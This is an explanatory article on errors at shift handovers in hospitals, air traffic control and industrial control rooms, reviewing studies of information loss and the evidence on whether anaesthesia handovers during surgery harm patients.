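# Shift handover errors in hospitals, air traffic control and plant control rooms

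## What is a shift handover, and how can it fail?

A shift handover is the transfer of continuing work from one person to another when the first goes off duty. Hospital wards, air traffic control centres and the control rooms of refineries and power stations run day and night, so their staff must regularly pass patients, aircraft or machinery to a colleague who was not there for the previous hours. American hospitals call this a "handoff". Air traffic controllers call it a position relief briefing, and traffic continues while one controller takes over from another. According to *Shift handover*, a guidance page from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, many industrial accidents have followed a failure of communication between shifts, and most of those involved planned maintenance.

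### What passes from one person to the other

*Tool*, a training page for hospital teams from the U.S. Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), defines a handover as a standardised method for transferring information along with authority and responsibility. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Operations Turnover* (1993), which covers its contractors' control rooms, defines it more narrowly as the "process of formally transferring duties and responsibilities from one person to another". In the guide, the newcomer gathers information before the transfer by reading the logs, inspecting the panels and talking with the person leaving.

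Information here means the state of the work, its recent history, the plan, and how sure people are of all this. Responsibility is the duty to act and to answer for the result. Authority is the right to decide, for instance to clear an aircraft to descend or to shut down a pump. The three are usually handed over together, but not always. A nurse who reads the notes before her shift has the information but not yet the responsibility, and a doctor covering for a colleague overnight may be responsible for a patient without feeling entitled to change the day team's plan. In an older guide, AHRQ used "handoff" for passing on responsibility and "signout" for passing on information.

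Hospitals also hand patients over when they move them, for example from intensive care to a general ward. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of handover protocols, treats these transfers as separate from shift handovers because they follow a change in the patient's illness and move the patient to a new team that provides a different type of care. A shift handover happens at a scheduled time, and the patient stays in the same bed while the staff change.

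### The four phases

In 1995 the researcher Grusenmeyer divided a shift change into four phases: end of shift, arrival, meeting and taking post. Suppose a night nurse relieves a day nurse on a surgical ward at nine in the evening. One patient had a bowel operation two days ago. The surgeon took out the patient's drain at noon, his potassium was low in the afternoon, and the laboratory has a second blood sample.

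At the end of the shift, the day nurse prepares for the handover by ringing the laboratory, updating the record and writing a list. In *Conceptualizing handover strategies at change of shift in the emergency department*, Lawrence, Tomolo and colleagues (2008) observed similar preparation at a veterans' hospital in Ohio. Doctors there chased results and hurried patients to the wards before the shift ended so that they would have fewer cases to hand over.

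The arrival of the incoming shift is the untidy part of a handover. The night nurse comes in, looks at the board and starts on the notes while the day nurse is still working. *Managing perturbations during handover meetings*, a study of hospital handovers, describes a meeting due to start at seven in the morning, when only two outgoing nurses had turned up. They updated their files and complained, people wandered in and out for about five minutes, and then everyone waited for a late colleague.

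In the meeting, the day nurse goes through her patients. For one patient, she explains that the drain is out, the potassium result should arrive by ten, and the night nurse should call the surgeon if the potassium is still low. The night nurse asks questions and then restates the plan so that the day nurse can correct it. This restatement is called a read-back, or "synthesis by receiver" in I-PASS, a much-studied American protocol for hospital handovers.

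The last phase is taking post. The night nurse goes to the bedside, checks what she has heard against the patient and the record, and takes over the ward phone. Lawrence and colleagues count this phase as lasting until the new person has resolved the cases she took over, which may take most of the night. Wilkinson and Lardner, in *Pass It On! Revisiting Shift Handover After Buncefield*, complain that industry concentrates on the meeting and neglects the preparation before it and the cross-checking after it.

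The overlap, the time when both people are at the post, determines how much of this they can do together. Le Bris, Tirilly and Toupin (2015), in *Le rôle de l’expérience et du collectif en situation de relève*, found an overlap of about 30 minutes among night nurses in two hospitals in the Paris region. At an aircraft factory in the same study, the evening team leader finished at half past midnight and the day leader started at half past seven, so they never met at that change and relied on written messages. NASA's shuttle mission control scheduled an hour of overlap, during which the outgoing controller could watch the incoming controller work and correct misunderstandings.

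### Five ways a handover fails

The simplest failure is an omission. In Tampa in 1995, a surgeon amputated the wrong leg of a patient named Willie King after one nurse passed the case to another without mentioning that a clerk had entered the wrong leg. *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (Patterson, Roth and colleagues, 2004) cites this omission as one of several contributing factors. Omissions are hard for the receiver to catch because she has no reason to ask about something she doesn't know exists. Checklists are useful for this reason, and the Department of Energy's guide sensibly suggests choosing what to put on one by considering the risks if somebody forgets to pass it on.

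An item can also be wrong. Montoya-Garrido, Rodríguez-Suárez and colleagues (2025), in *Shift-to-Shift Information Transfer*, interviewed 15 nurses at a hospital in Gran Canaria whose electronic handover form kept listing drains and catheters after staff had removed them. An outdated entry looks exactly like a current one, so a night nurse who trusts such a form will look for a drain that was removed at noon. The nurses still preferred the electronic system to paper.

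A handover can also fail when the receiver hears an item but does not absorb it. For example, the night nurse nods at "potassium" but thinks of the patient in the next bed, and never looks for the result. *Safe Communication at Shift Handover* (Adamson, Lardner and Miller, 1995) explains why this is so common. The listener builds the meaning from what she already understands about the situation, rather than receiving it intact from the speaker. If both people have worked the same run of shifts, they understand the situation in largely the same way and a few words are enough. After a long absence, during a plant upset, or between an experienced worker and a beginner, their understanding differs, and only feedback from the listener can reveal the difference.

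Incoming staff often give little feedback during a handover. *Medical handovers*, a study of how doctors talk during handovers, found that the incoming physician rarely took an active part until the closing stages. Patterson and colleagues drew on observations in mission control, two Canadian nuclear plants, a railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre, and found no read-back during handovers in any of them.

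Parke, Hobbs and Kanki tested this in a laboratory for *Passing the Baton*. Fifty people took turns replacing "corroded" nuts and washers on bolts. Each worked for ten minutes, then spent five on a briefing for the next person. When they left only written notes, an average of 6.2 of the eight bolts ended up with errors. When they also met face to face, the average fell to 3.5. Receivers asked an average of 3.7 questions per meeting and givers asked one, so givers seldom checked whether the receiver had understood. Participants found it harder to receive a handover than to give one. Questions probably do not explain the whole improvement, because notes with a video recording, which receivers could not question, did almost as well (3.6 bolts).

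Giving a briefing also takes attention away from the work. While the day nurse describes her eighth patient, her second patient's oxygen level may be falling. *Human Performance Analysis of Processes for Retrieving Beidou Satellite Navigation System* found that operators at a control centre for Beidou, China's satellite navigation system, took longer to restore service when a breakdown happened during the handover period. The handover slowed the restoration stage, which averaged 53 minutes, but not the first diagnosis, which averaged about three. The researchers suggest this is because operators set the briefing aside during a short emergency but cannot give a long emergency their full attention.

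The last failure is confusion over who is responsible. The laboratory rings at five past nine to report a dangerously low potassium level, and each nurse assumes that the other will call the surgeon. AHRQ names this kind of confusion as a major contributor to medical error. Its rule is that the person handing over stays accountable until the receiver has acknowledged the transfer. Some workplaces mark the transfer with a visible action. In the nuclear plants that Patterson and colleagues describe, the incoming operator took the outgoing operator's seat at the desk. An ambulance dispatcher told them it was "almost insulting" to plug in one's headphones before the other person had given up the post.

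### Three workplaces compared

These failures matter more in some workplaces than in others, most obviously because conditions change at different speeds. An airliner at cruising height covers roughly eight miles a minute, so the traffic is already different after a controller has spent two minutes catching up. Most ward patients' conditions change over hours, although an unstable patient may need treatment and a new blood test every two hours. A refinery or power station can run steadily for a whole shift and then change within minutes when something goes wrong. Controllers also change places far more often, about every hour and a half according to Wilkinson and Lardner, while many plant operators and nurses work for twelve hours.

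The newcomer can find some of what a poor briefing missed on a display or in a record, but what these leave out also differs between the three workplaces. A radar screen shows where the aircraft are, but much less of what the last controller meant to do with them. Controllers have a mnemonic, PRAWNS, for some of the background: air pressure, runway in use, area sectors, weather, non-standard priority information, and the strips that carry flight data. In a plant, the panel may look normal even though somebody has disabled a relief valve, silenced an alarm or fitted a temporary electrical bypass. The U.S. Department of Energy advises operators to list such changes on the handover checklist. Hospital records hold far more history than a radar screen or a plant panel, but they can be out of date, as in Gran Canaria, and they are a poor guide to how much the day doctor doubted her own diagnosis.

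Controllers cannot pause air traffic while they hand over. A hospital ward can put off routine tasks for twenty minutes, but staff must still respond to a cardiac arrest. Plant operators have the most flexibility. The process keeps running, but managers can hold back other jobs, keep visitors out of the control room and, as HSE recommends, plan maintenance so that it finishes within one shift. In all four workplaces that Patterson and colleagues studied, people finished short tasks before transferring responsibility, but they rarely delayed the handover for long.

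### Why organisations change people at all

Workplaces need handovers because the work goes on longer than one person can, and because long shifts cause fatigue. In a study of critical care nurses that AHRQ cites, the risk of error almost doubled on shifts of 12.5 hours or more. But limiting hours creates more handovers. Eight-hour shifts need three handovers a day instead of the two needed with twelve-hour shifts, and AHRQ notes that restrictions on duty hours have made handovers within hospital units more frequent.

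A handover can also catch mistakes by bringing in someone with an independent view. Someone who has spent ten hours on a problem may stick to a wrong explanation despite evidence against it, which psychologists call a fixation error. A newcomer has no stake in that explanation. During 16 handovers at mission control, incoming staff asked 75 questions, eight of which were attempts to catch a mistake ("Do you know that for sure?"). This benefit may be weaker on twelve-hour rotas, where the same two people often relieve each other. Wilkinson and Lardner point out that a mistaken picture can then pass back and forth between them without anyone challenging it.

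Passing a task from one person to another causes extra errors, delay and work that would not arise if the first person kept it. Some of this is visible, such as the minutes the two people spend talking. The rest appears later, when the new person repeats a job, fails to finish one that was half done, or abandons a plan without knowing the reason for it.

The same question arises for approvers, the people whose consent an organisation requires before an AI system carries out a specified action. An AI system can work for days without a break, so the organisation has to rotate its approvers. Each new approver must then judge requests that resulted from events they did not see.

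Measuring the continuity cost is harder than defining it. Handover failures usually contribute to a chain of other failures and seldom cause harm alone. There is also confounding, a misleading association that arises because the cases with a handover differ in other ways from those without one. Imagine a hospital that performs 200 simple operations and 100 complex ones. Complex operations last longer, so more of them run past a shift change. They are also more dangerous. Suppose that handovers do no harm whatever:

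| Operations with complications | With a handover | Without a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 of 20 (5%) | 9 of 180 (5%) |
| Complex | 16 of 80 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All | 17 of 100 (17%) | 13 of 200 (6.5%) |

Among simple operations, and among complex ones, the complication rate is the same with or without a handover. The bottom row shows nearly triple the rate with a handover because it combines the two groups. Researchers can separate operations this way only by features that somebody recorded, which may not include a patient's frailty or a surgeon's bad day. A randomised trial avoids this problem by letting chance decide which patients have a handover.

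## How much information is lost when shifts change?

Lost information is easier to measure than harm because researchers can create the information themselves. They invent patients, give one person all the facts, have that person hand over to a colleague, and count the facts the colleague then knows. From this they calculate retention, the share of the outgoing person's relevant information that the incoming person has after the handover.

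### Chains of simulated handovers

In 2005, Pothier and colleagues tested how much information about 12 fictional patients nurses retained over five consecutive handovers. *Patient Safety and Quality* (2008), a US government handbook for nurses edited by Hughes, summarises the results. When the nurses only spoke, they retained 0% to 26% of the information, and in two of the cycles they lost all of it. When receivers also took notes, they retained 31% to 58%. When the nurses spoke and passed on a printed sheet of patient information, retention stayed above 96%. False information was introduced only in the speech-only handovers.

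In 2007 Bhabra and colleagues made the same comparison with doctors. Speech alone preserved 2.5% of the information, speech with notes 85.5% and a printed sheet 99%. Both experiments had similar results for speech and the printed sheet, but the doctors' notes preserved far more than the nurses'. The quality of notes presumably depends on who takes them and how much time they have, so neither figure for note-taking is very reliable as a general rate.

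Handing over twelve patients by speech alone is a harsh test, because most people can't remember that many. Nurses on real wards carry scraps of paper that the handbook calls "cheat sheets", and they can also visit their patients at the bedside. But recall can be poor even without a chain of handovers. In another experiment that the handbook cites, nurses who listened to taped reports recalled between 20% and 34% of the information.

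The printed sheet scored nearly perfectly partly because it started out with every fact on it. On a real ward, someone has to fill in the sheet, and facts can be lost at that step. *Standardised proformas improve patient handover*, an audit of trauma patients' handovers, found that a structured form raised the share of data passed on from 73% to 93%. The auditors counted only what was on paper. They stayed away from the meetings because their presence might have changed how the doctors behaved.

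A handover sheet can also contain too much information, a problem that counting retained items would not reveal. Montoya-Garrido and colleagues interviewed a nurse who did not want to read about red and green blood tubes. Her hospital's electronic form also offered her newborn-care tasks, although she worked with adults. She had to find the diagnosis and the day's events among these details.

Some kinds of information seem to be lost faster than others. *Measured and perceived handover effectiveness among nurse, paramedic and medical students* reports a simulation of successive handovers in which the heaviest losses were in background information and how the patient had responded to treatment. Losing information about the patient's response is worrying because the next person needs it to decide whether to continue the treatment.

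A 2025 trial, *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services and Pediatric Emergency Department*, tested memory after a delay, which is closer to what night-shift staff have to do. Emergency physicians took over children from rescue crews. About fifteen minutes later, they remembered an average of 7.6 key items before a structured handover format was introduced and 8.9 at the end of the trial. Staff who heard more key items also remembered more, so extra relevant detail did not obviously make them forget the rest. However, these were transfers between teams rather than shift changes, and a ward nurse has to remember the information for twelve hours.

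### What givers say and what receivers understand

On real wards, staff handing over patients leave much of the information unsaid. For *What are covering doctors told about their patients?*, researchers taped doctors at a teaching hospital giving 503 patient handovers. The median handover took 35 seconds. Only half described the patient's current condition, and in 59% the receiver asked no questions. Brevity alone does not explain the omissions, because one doctor covered the diagnosis, history, medicines, current condition and overnight tasks in 42 seconds.

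In *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024) compared what doctors said in each handover with what three senior doctors agreed was essential. Thirty doctors at the University Hospitals of Geneva took over four simulated patients, dealt with calls from nurses, and then handed over six patients to a colleague. On average, they mentioned 52% of the essential content, with individuals ranging from 16% to 68%. Only 37% of what they said was on the senior doctors' list.

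Supervisors in Geneva had about six and a half more years of experience than residents but did no better. Huber and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may leave more unsaid. They also acknowledge that experts differ about what is essential, so another panel might have scored the same handovers higher or lower. The 52% figure is a rough upper limit on retention, because it counts what the giver said without measuring how much the receiver absorbed.

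In *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication* (2010), Chang, Arora and colleagues interviewed interns (doctors in their first year of training) at a children's hospital in Chicago. Each outgoing intern predicted which points about a patient the incoming intern would list as most important, and the reasons for them. The incoming intern then made the list. Across 72 patients, the point that the outgoing intern considered most important failed to get across 60% of the time, although the outgoing intern believed it had.

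The handovers took place under better conditions than in many hospitals. UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010) describes a designated room, 10 to 15 minutes of conversation and supervision by more experienced physicians. The interns could consult the written handover during the interviews. Both sides rated the quality of their handovers highly.

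Some of the 60% may reflect different priorities rather than forgetting. An incoming intern who left an allergy off her list may have remembered it but thought other points mattered more. She would then have missed only how important the outgoing intern considered it, but that can still hurt the patient if the night is busy and the covering doctor has time for only one thing. Chang and colleagues also completed only 59% of the eligible interviews, and the interns they missed may have been the busiest.

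The overconfidence fits a general finding in psychology that speakers think their words are clearer than they are, because they already know what they mean. Boaz Keysar, a psychologist who worked on the study, had thought that people might take more care to be understood when the stakes were high, but they did not. The students in the simulated chain, however, underestimated how much of the non-clinical information they had passed on. It seems safest to conclude that people judge their own handovers badly, and that a hospital learns little by asking its staff whether handovers go well.

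### Gaps that come to light during the shift

In field studies, researchers ask the incoming doctors what went wrong and trace it back to the handover. Unlike a count of missing items, this can show which of them someone needed.

For *Consequences of inadequate sign-out for patient care*, Horwitz, Moin and Krumholz (2008) recorded doctors' spoken handovers and collected the written ones before asking about problems, so they could check a complaint such as "nobody told me" against the recording. According to Medical Xpress' *Study takes a closer look at safety gaps during patient 'sign out'* (2008), the doctors identified 24 problems among 319 patients over 12 days, or about one for every 13 patients. Some patients received delayed, inappropriate or repeated care. In many of the other cases, the doctors redid work or spent time finding out what the day team had already done.

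The rate of one problem per 13 patients reported in interviews is low compared with the losses in the simulations. On most nights, presumably, nobody needs the missing item, or somebody finds it in time. Doctors can also report only the gaps they notice. In the hospital recordings, receivers rarely recognised omissions and distortions unless a patient came to harm, so the true number of gaps is higher than the interviews suggest.

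In 2004, an investigator interviewed 26 interns on the adult wards of the University of Chicago, who had 82 patients between them, and asked whether anything bad had happened or nearly happened because of a poor handover. They described 25 incidents. In some, the handover left out information such as an active illness, a drug or a pending test. Others arose from how the handover was done, for example without a face-to-face meeting or with illegible notes. One covering intern received more than six calls about a patient with very high blood pressure, and learned from the chart that it had been high for two days. The patient needed a lot of intravenous medication, and the patient's usual intern, interviewed the next day, complained that nobody had mentioned it.

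In 21 of the 25 incidents, the intern was unsure what to do or why somebody had done something. In nearly half, the intern tried to resolve the uncertainty by reading the chart, questioning the patient, finding a colleague or repeating a test. In five of the worst events the interns recalled from the past year, staff resuscitated a patient who had an order against resuscitation, because the written handover did not include the order. The investigator had asked for bad events, so these cases cannot show how often a handover leads to one. To find out whether patients fare worse overall after a handover, researchers need to compare them with patients who had none.

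### The arithmetic of repeated handovers

A small loss at each handover can compound into a large one. If each handover preserves a share r of the information left by the previous one, the share remaining after n handovers is rⁿ. For example, if each handover preserves 90%, about 59% remains after five.

| Kept at each handover | After 3 handovers | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
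| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |

A patient who spends five days on a ward with twelve-hour shifts goes through about ten handovers. If every handover keeps the same share of the information, a chain that retains 31% after five handovers has kept about 79% at each step, and one that retains 58% has kept about 90%. Most of the information can therefore be lost even if no one performs terribly.

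The formula is correct only if every surviving item has the same chance of surviving the next handover. Real items differ, and lasting differences between them always make retention over repeated handovers higher than the formula predicts. If half the items, such as names and diagnoses, always get through and the other half get through 80% of the time, the first handover still keeps 90% on average. After five handovers, 66% remains instead of 59%, because items that always get through make up a growing share of the survivors. In the extreme case, one tenth of the items never gets through and the rest always does, so retention stays at 90% however many handovers follow.

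Less information can also survive than the formula predicts, because whoever gives the second handover usually knows the patient less well than whoever gave the first. At the hospital in the taped study, most day teams handed their patients to an on-call intern, who handed them to a night doctor a few hours later. Of these second handovers, 22% omitted or distorted important information from the first. Interns also described the current condition of their own patients 57% of the time, but did so only 43% of the time for other interns' patients. The 22% shouldn't be used as the formula's loss rate, because it counts handovers with a fault, and a faulty handover may have lost only one item out of twenty.

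Wards also differ from a chain of strangers because the same staff return. When the day nurse comes back in the morning, she still remembers most of what she knew the evening before, so the night nurse only has to tell her what changed. Five handovers between the same two nurses should lose far less information than five handovers along a line of six people.

The incoming worker may recover some of what the handover dropped. If they find a share c of it, the effective retention rises from r to r + c(1 − r). With r = 0.9 and c = 0.5, it becomes 0.95, and 77% of the information remains after five handovers. The handbook cites observations in which 84.6% of what nurses said at handover could have gone into the medical record, so a good record could in principle restore most of it. However, Drach-Zahavy and Hadid (2015), in *Nursing handovers as resilient points of care*, examined 200 nurse handovers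 and found documentation missing in nearly half of the patients' files. The incoming worker must also suspect that something is missing, and searching for it takes time even when it succeeds.

Finally, r gives every item equal weight. If the Geneva experts were right that almost two thirds of what doctors said was unnecessary, a handover could lose a great deal without consequence. But important items are lost too. In Chicago, even the point that the giver ranked first failed to get across 60% of the time. At 90% retention, the receiver may have missed the patient's occupation or his penicillin allergy. The formula is useful for showing how quickly losses can build up, but it is a poor guide to what information about a particular patient has been lost.

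### Lost facts and lost reasoning

The surgical patient whose potassium was low in the afternoon might also take digoxin, a heart drug that becomes more dangerous when potassium is low. His potassium result is a fact, while the day nurse's worry about the danger of low potassium with digoxin and the surgeon's decision against another treatment are reasoning. The night nurse can look up the result, but she can recover the reasoning only if somebody wrote it down, she works it out herself, or she rings a colleague who may be asleep.

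Pothier and Bhabra counted facts in their simulated handover chains, while Chang and colleagues also measured reasoning. For 60% of the items, the two interns did not agree on the rationale, such as why a patient was on a particular drug or why someone should contact the family doctor. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, since two doctors can have different good reasons for the same test. But a doctor who misunderstands why a patient takes a drug may wrongly stop it.

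Doctors studied by Horwitz and colleagues were more often confused about a patient's overall condition, or the purpose of a test, than about factual details. Horwitz argues that a handover should help the covering team act as the day team would, and that doctors waste it by reciting facts the covering team can easily find. In the recordings, when interns gave advice about what might go wrong overnight, they included both a plan and a reason for it only 32% of the time. This rose to 58% when a senior resident was in the room.

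In 54% of the Geneva handovers, doctors did not mention any problems that might arise. This figure somewhat overstates the failure, because in three of the eight cases the experts did not expect them to. But in one of the cases where the experts did expect it, only 27% of the doctors did so.

Rejected options are the least studied part of a handover. None of these experiments counted how often the newcomer learned what her predecessor had considered and decided against. The 2004 interviews come closest. Some of the worst events involved a decision that the day team had never explained, such as not starting antibiotics, and the covering intern was left to question it. For *Medical handovers*, researchers in the Netherlands asked both physicians in a questionnaire whether they interpreted a case the same way and expected the same developments. That would be a better test of shared reasoning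 than a count of facts, but the paper analyses only the conversations.

The Chicago study suggests one way to get more information across. Incoming interns picked up 65% of the tasks and 69% of the advice about what to do if something happened, compared with 38% of the items that were simply knowledge. The person handing over can therefore improve the chances of getting a worry across by turning it into an instruction, such as "If the potassium is still low at ten, call the surgeon." The night nurse will probably remember that, but it covers only the situation the day nurse foresaw. If the patient's pulse becomes irregular at half past nine, before the result arrives, the night nurse needs to know about the digoxin.

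## Do handovers harm patients?

Surgery offers the best test because hospital records show which operations were handed from one anaesthetist to another and which patients died afterwards. An anaesthetist keeps the patient unconscious and adjusts drugs, fluids and breathing from minute to minute. When a shift ends during an operation, a colleague takes over. In Ontario the replacement claims payment under a separate billing code, so researchers can find the operations that one anaesthetist began and another finished. They call this a complete handover, to distinguish it from a short break after which the first anaesthetist returns.

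### Hospital records

Jones and colleagues used the billing code to study 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario between 2009 and 2015, of whom only 1.9% had a complete handover. *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026) gives the study's risk ratio for death within 30 days as 1.45, meaning that patients with a handover were 45% more likely to die, after adjustment for age, illness, type of surgery and other recorded differences. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that would fit the data, was 1.19 to 1.76. The adjusted death rates were 3.9% with a handover and 2.7% without. For death, readmission and major complications combined, the rates were 36% and 29%. If handovers caused the whole difference, they harmed about one in 15 of the patients who had one.

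The gap was wider in heart surgery. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality Among Adults* (Sun, Jones and colleagues, 2022) followed 102,156 heart surgery patients in Ontario, of whom 1,926 had a complete handover. Within 30 days, 6.9% of those 1,926 died, compared with 2.2% of the rest. But the patients with a handover were already sicker. Almost 15% of them had emergency operations, against 5% of the others, and they were four times as likely to be in cardiogenic shock, when the heart cannot pump enough blood.

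To allow for this, Sun and colleagues estimated each patient's chance of having a handover from the recorded features of the patient, the operation and the doctors. They gave extra weight to patients who had a handover when one was unlikely, such as during a short, routine bypass, and to those who had none when one was likely. After weighting, the two groups were similar on the recorded features, but 4.2% of patients with a handover died, compared with 2.2% of those without. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 1.89 (interval 1.41 to 2.54) at 30 days and 1.66 at one year.

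Sun and colleagues also counted severe strokes, new heart failure, new dialysis, dependence on a ventilator and admission to long-term care. These were not significantly more common after a handover, and at one year they were slightly less common. This fits poorly with the idea that lost information killed these patients, because poor care that nearly doubled deaths should also have left more survivors with lasting damage. However, patients who died early could not later develop these problems.

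American hospitals report smaller effects. *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care* (Saager et al., 2014) examined 138,932 adults at the Cleveland Clinic, where about 40% of operations had at least one handover. The share of patients who died in hospital or had a major complication rose from 8.8% with no handover to 21.2% with four or more. After adjustment, each handover was associated with 8% higher odds of these outcomes (odds ratio 1.08, 1.05 to 1.10). Odds are the number of patients with a bad outcome divided by the number without one, so four handovers would raise the rate from 8.8% to only about 11.6%. Most of the rise to 21.2% therefore seems to reflect the kind of operation that needs several anaesthetists.

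Two other large studies found no clear link between handovers and harm. Terekhov and colleagues analysed 140,754 anaesthetics at an American university hospital and calculated an odds ratio of 0.957 per handover (0.895 to 1.022), according to the abstract of *Anesthesia Care Handovers and Risk of Adverse Outcomes*. Kannampallil and colleagues studied 78,321 children's operations and calculated 0.92 (0.75 to 1.13). The children's study was too imprecise to rule out a small harm, but Terekhov's interval excludes even the 1.08 from the Cleveland study.

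### The HandiCAP trial

Doctors at 12 German centres avoided the problem of unrecorded differences by running HandiCAP, the only randomised trial among the 14 studies that Zou and colleagues found.

*EA22 Impact of Anaesthesia Handover on Morbidity and Mortality*, a conference report on the trial, describes the patients as adults due to have major surgery of at least two hours between June 2019 and June 2021. All had severe disease or disease that constantly threatened their lives (grade 3 or 4 on the scale anaesthetists use to rate illness before an operation). In the handover group, the first anaesthetist typically left 144 minutes into the anaesthetic and a second took over completely. The median anaesthetic lasted 267 minutes, so the second anaesthetist usually still had much of the operation to manage.

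The HandiCAP trial's main outcome combined death, readmission and serious complications within 30 days. *Impact of Handover of Anesthesia Care on Adverse Postoperative Outcomes (HandiCAP)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, lists heart attack, stroke, pneumonia, sepsis and kidney injury among the complications. Jones and colleagues used a similar outcome, so the two studies are unusually easy to compare.

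The combined outcome occurred in 268 of 891 patients with a handover and 284 of 881 without one (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.72 to 1.10), although the investigators had expected handovers to do harm. Serious complications occurred in 22% of patients in both groups. Readmission rates were 13% with a handover and 16% without, and death rates were 2.1% and 3.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

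Zou and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias in one respect, because the supervisors who arranged the handovers knew which group each patient was in. For example, a supervisor who was worried about a patient might have sent a more capable replacement. The trial lost only 2.5% of its patients between randomisation and analysis (1,817 fell to 1,772).

### How much harm could the trial have missed?

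There could still be a difference, even though the study did not find a significant one. About 32 of every 100 patients without a handover had the combined outcome. At that rate, the interval for the odds ratio corresponds to a range from about 7 fewer bad outcomes per 100 handovers to about 2 more.

The Ontario estimate was about 7 more per 100, with an interval from 4.5 to 9.1. HandiCAP's result therefore contradicts it, at least for the patients and hospitals in the trial. The death figures also seem to conflict with Ontario's, although they are less certain. The percentages correspond to about 19 deaths with a handover and 30 without. A rough calculation from those numbers puts the risk ratio between 0.36 and 1.10, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.45 from Ontario.

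HandiCAP's result is compatible with Cleveland's. Cleveland's odds ratio of 1.08 would mean about 1.7 extra bad outcomes per 100 handovers, which is just inside HandiCAP's confidence interval. A trial would need about 24,000 patients, more than 13 times as many as HandiCAP had, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. The effect would still matter, because a hospital that hands over 1,000 such operations a year would have about 17 more patients who died, returned to hospital or had a serious complication.

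### Why the results conflict

The obvious suspect is confounding by long, complex operations. O’Reilly-Shah, Melanson and colleagues (2019), in *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, tested how much this matters at two hospitals run by Emory University. Among 12,111 operations, 19.6% of patients had a complication or readmission when the supervising anaesthetist changed, against 13.3% when the same one stayed. The odds ratio changed as they adjusted for more differences:

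| Adjusted for | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.58 (1.41 to 1.77) |
| Age, sex and general health | 1.51 (1.35 to 1.70) |
| Also length, complexity, and evening or weekend start | 1.05 (0.92 to 1.19) |

Differences between the operations, rather than between the patients, explained nearly all of the gap. Operations with a handover lasted 246 minutes on average, compared with 131 minutes for those without.

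Both Ontario studies adjusted for the length of the operation, but perhaps too crudely. Sun and colleagues sorted heart operations into three bands, and the middle one ran from five hours to almost eight. Within that band, longer operations were presumably still more likely to include a handover. Jones and colleagues used ten bands, which is better, but the top band still groups long operations with extremely long ones.

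A long operation may also be a sign of trouble. If a patient bleeds heavily, the surgeon needs more time, and the shift ends before the operation does. The bleeding then leads to both the handover and the bad outcome. Liu, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Handover of anesthesia care is associated with an increased risk of delirium*, studied 700 older patients in Beijing who went to intensive care after surgery. Those with a handover had lost a median of 400 ml of blood, compared with 100 ml for the others. Delirium was more common after a handover (22.5% against 14.7%), with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.79. But the confidence interval was wide (1.01 to 3.16), and the adjustment did not include blood loss or the length of the operation.

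Adjusting for the length of surgery could hide real harm. If a newcomer works more slowly and the patient suffers because the operation takes longer, an analysis that compares only operations of equal length would miss this. HandiCAP randomly assigned patients to have a handover or not, and the length of surgery did not differ between the two groups. This suggests that long operations lead to handovers, rather than handovers making operations longer.

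Evening work is a weaker explanation than it seems. At Emory, only 3.2% of operations with a handover started in the evening, overnight or at a weekend, compared with 4.4% of those without. But an operation that starts at two in the afternoon can easily finish at night. Liu and colleagues suggest that their handover patients, who had usually changed anaesthetist in the late afternoon, returned to the ward late and slept badly, which can itself bring on delirium. HandiCAP excluded night and weekend surgery, so it provides no evidence about handovers at two in the morning, when the person handing over may be exhausted and few colleagues are around to help.

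Staff in a trial may also hand over more carefully than usual. The centres had no standard protocol, but Melanie Meersch-Dini of University Hospital Münster said in a talk, summarised by Rethinking Clinical Trials, that the investigators told anaesthetists what information to pass on, though not how. That guidance is a modest form of checklist, and everyone in the trial knew that the results were being recorded.

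Some evidence suggests that the quality of the handover matters. Saha and colleagues studied 121,077 patients at an American hospital and found an overall odds ratio of 1.09 (1.05 to 1.12). Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Quality Improvement Initiative Increased Patient Safety and Reduced Adverse Effects During Handovers* (2023) describes a structured handover tool that may have reduced harm, but the study was retrospective, so something else may have improved at the same time. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Improving Surgical Patient Outcomes* lists a randomised trial of 4,500 patients that compares an electronic handover aid with usual care. The trial was due to finish in May 2026, according to its listing (Syfrah, 2024).

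German operating theatres have another safeguard, a supervisor who covers three or four theatres and can presumably stay on when the anaesthetist in the room changes. In Ontario one physician usually looks after one patient, so a complete handover removes the only anaesthetist who knew the case. The Cleveland data give little support to the idea that this difference matters, because the odds ratio there was 1.07 whether the supervisor or the person in the room changed.

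Handovers are also far rarer in some hospitals than in others. They occurred in 1.9% of operations in the Ontario studies, which found large effects, and in about 40% at Cleveland and in Saha's study, which found small ones. Where anaesthetists normally finish their own cases, the cases they hand over may be operations that ran far longer than planned. Or people who hand over every day may be better at it. The pattern doesn't always hold, since Terekhov and Kannampallil found no harm at hospitals where only 7% or 8% of operations had a handover.

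Case selection probably accounts for most of the large Ontario effect. The Emory figures show that selection can produce an association of that size, and the trial, in which randomization removed the selection, found no sign of one. Night work and unusually careless handovers could account for some of the rest. It is still quite possible that handovers cause a small amount of harm on average.

### The 2026 meta-analysis

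In June 2026, Zou and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. It covers 1,074,240 patients in HandiCAP and 13 retrospective cohort studies, which use existing records. Eight of the studies reported deaths and complications together, and their pooled ratio was 1.44 (1.23 to 1.69). The ratio for deaths alone was 1.49. Zou and colleagues conclude that handovers typically raise the risks for surgical patients, though elsewhere in the paper they say they could not establish cause and effect.

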